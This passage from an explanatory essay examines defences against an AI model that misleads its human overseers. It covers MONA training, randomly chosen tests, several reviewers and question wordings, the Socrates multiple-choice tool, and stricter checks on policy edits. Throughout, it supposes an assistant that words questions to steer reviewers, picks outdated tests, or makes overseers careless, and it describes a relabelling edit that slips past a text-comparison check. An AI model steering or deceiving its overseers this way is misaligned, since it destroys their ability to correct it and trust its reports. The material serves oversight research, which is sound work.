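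*MONA* (2025) describes a training method designed to prevent tricks that take several steps. It rewards the immediate result of each action plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, but not what actually happens later. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing from sending a week of harmless queries to make the overseer careless. It could still gain from one misleading question, because the method leaves single-step tricks to other defences.

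Separate software could also choose the examples that go with a question. If it drew three of the project's tests at random, the coding assistant couldn't select three outdated ones. But random examples often don't show the difference between the two readings. If only one test in 50 showed it, three random tests would include that test about 6 percent of the time.

### Using several reviewers and wordings

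Asking more people doesn't help if they all see the same misleading question. Suppose reading D is correct, but the assistant's wording makes each reviewer choose C with probability 0.6. If three reviewers see this wording and answer independently, the majority chooses C about 65 percent of the time, so the extra reviewers make the result slightly worse. Now suppose two of the three see wordings written by someone else, and each chooses C with probability 0.1. The majority then chooses C about 12 percent of the time.

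This uses three answers per case, so a budget of 100 answers covers only 33 cases. It may be worth using on a random sample, because comparing the wordings can expose steering. Over 50 cases like this one, the assistant's wording would produce about 30 answers of "C", and each of the other wordings would produce about five.

Disagreement between reviewers over a single case is weak evidence that someone is trying to mislead them. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and asked each to label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45, although nobody was trying to mislead either. Rewording the question also can't correct a misleading case. If a seller's advertisement includes a false claim to be educational, every reviewer sees that claim however the question is worded.

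### Showing rival readings side by side

Reviewers are harder to steer if they can see what each reading would do. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions to find out which program a user wants. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She supplies one edited photo, but it also fits programs that blur everyone who isn't smiling or everyone who isn't blonde.

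Socrates looks for a situation where the candidate programs give different results. For example, it describes an imaginary photo of Alice with a smiling, dark-haired person and a blonde person who isn't smiling, and asks which faces should stay sharp. Each answer option represents a group of programs that would give the same kind of result. The tool makes the groups as equal as it can, so that any answer eliminates many candidates. If 100 programs split into groups of 40, 30, 20 and 10, even the least useful answer eliminates 60. A KWIK learner may eliminate only one hypothesis per query if an adversary chooses the cases.

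In a study of 18 computer science students, Barnaby and colleagues compared these questions with ordinary ones, which ask the user to supply the correct output for a given input. The students answered 88.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1 percent of the ordinary ones. They averaged 48 seconds per multiple-choice question and 56 per ordinary one, but the time difference was statistically significant in only one of the four types of task.

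In a separate test with simulated users who never made mistakes, Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks, while the older methods failed in 15 to 24 percent. Real users would do worse because Socrates permanently discards every program that contradicts an answer, so one mistake can eliminate the right one. At the students' accuracy, and if their mistakes were independent, the chance of answering four questions correctly would be about 61 percent, compared with about 17 percent for the ordinary questions.

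Nobody in the study tried to mislead the users, but the list of options gives an attacker something new to manipulate. A language model turns Socrates' logical options into plain English, so a biased model could make one option sound more attractive. The correct reading may also be missing from the candidate programs. In the photo example, "none of the above" stands for the remaining candidates, such as a program that blurs everyone except the person on the far left. A user who chose it because no candidate was right would leave the tool with only wrong programs. A safer design would add a separate answer for "you have misunderstood me" that discards the list and starts again.

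A content filter that listed the readings would catch some false ambiguity before it reached the overseer. When the seller adds "for educational purposes" to an advertisement, both of the filter's readings still lead to "remove", so the overseer would have nothing to decide. The filter would have to take its readings from the platform's own rules and records, because if it took one from the post, it could accept the seller's version as a second reading.

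The options should also describe results, because a harmless-looking change of wording can have large effects. Lee and Lee tried 90 edits to the rules of their simulated dataspace, six of which changed only the sensitivity label on a piece of data. One of the six relabelled the recipient of a shipment as public information, which looks like a clerical correction but allowed 80 types of request that the system had previously refused. The policy text stayed the same, so an automated check that compared the old and new texts passed all six edits. A second version of the check, which treated every change of label as a change to the policy, flagged all six for human review.

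Lee and Lee didn't test whether a human reviewer would then have refused the edits. The stricter check also used more of the reviewers' time. In an earlier test in which most drafts were attacks, it raised the share of drafts needing human review from 37 to 71 percent, and it flagged all 30 harmless edits that only made data more protected. Lee and Lee estimate that the share would rise from 0.5 to 2.8 percent if 99 percent of drafts were harmless and few of those changed a label.
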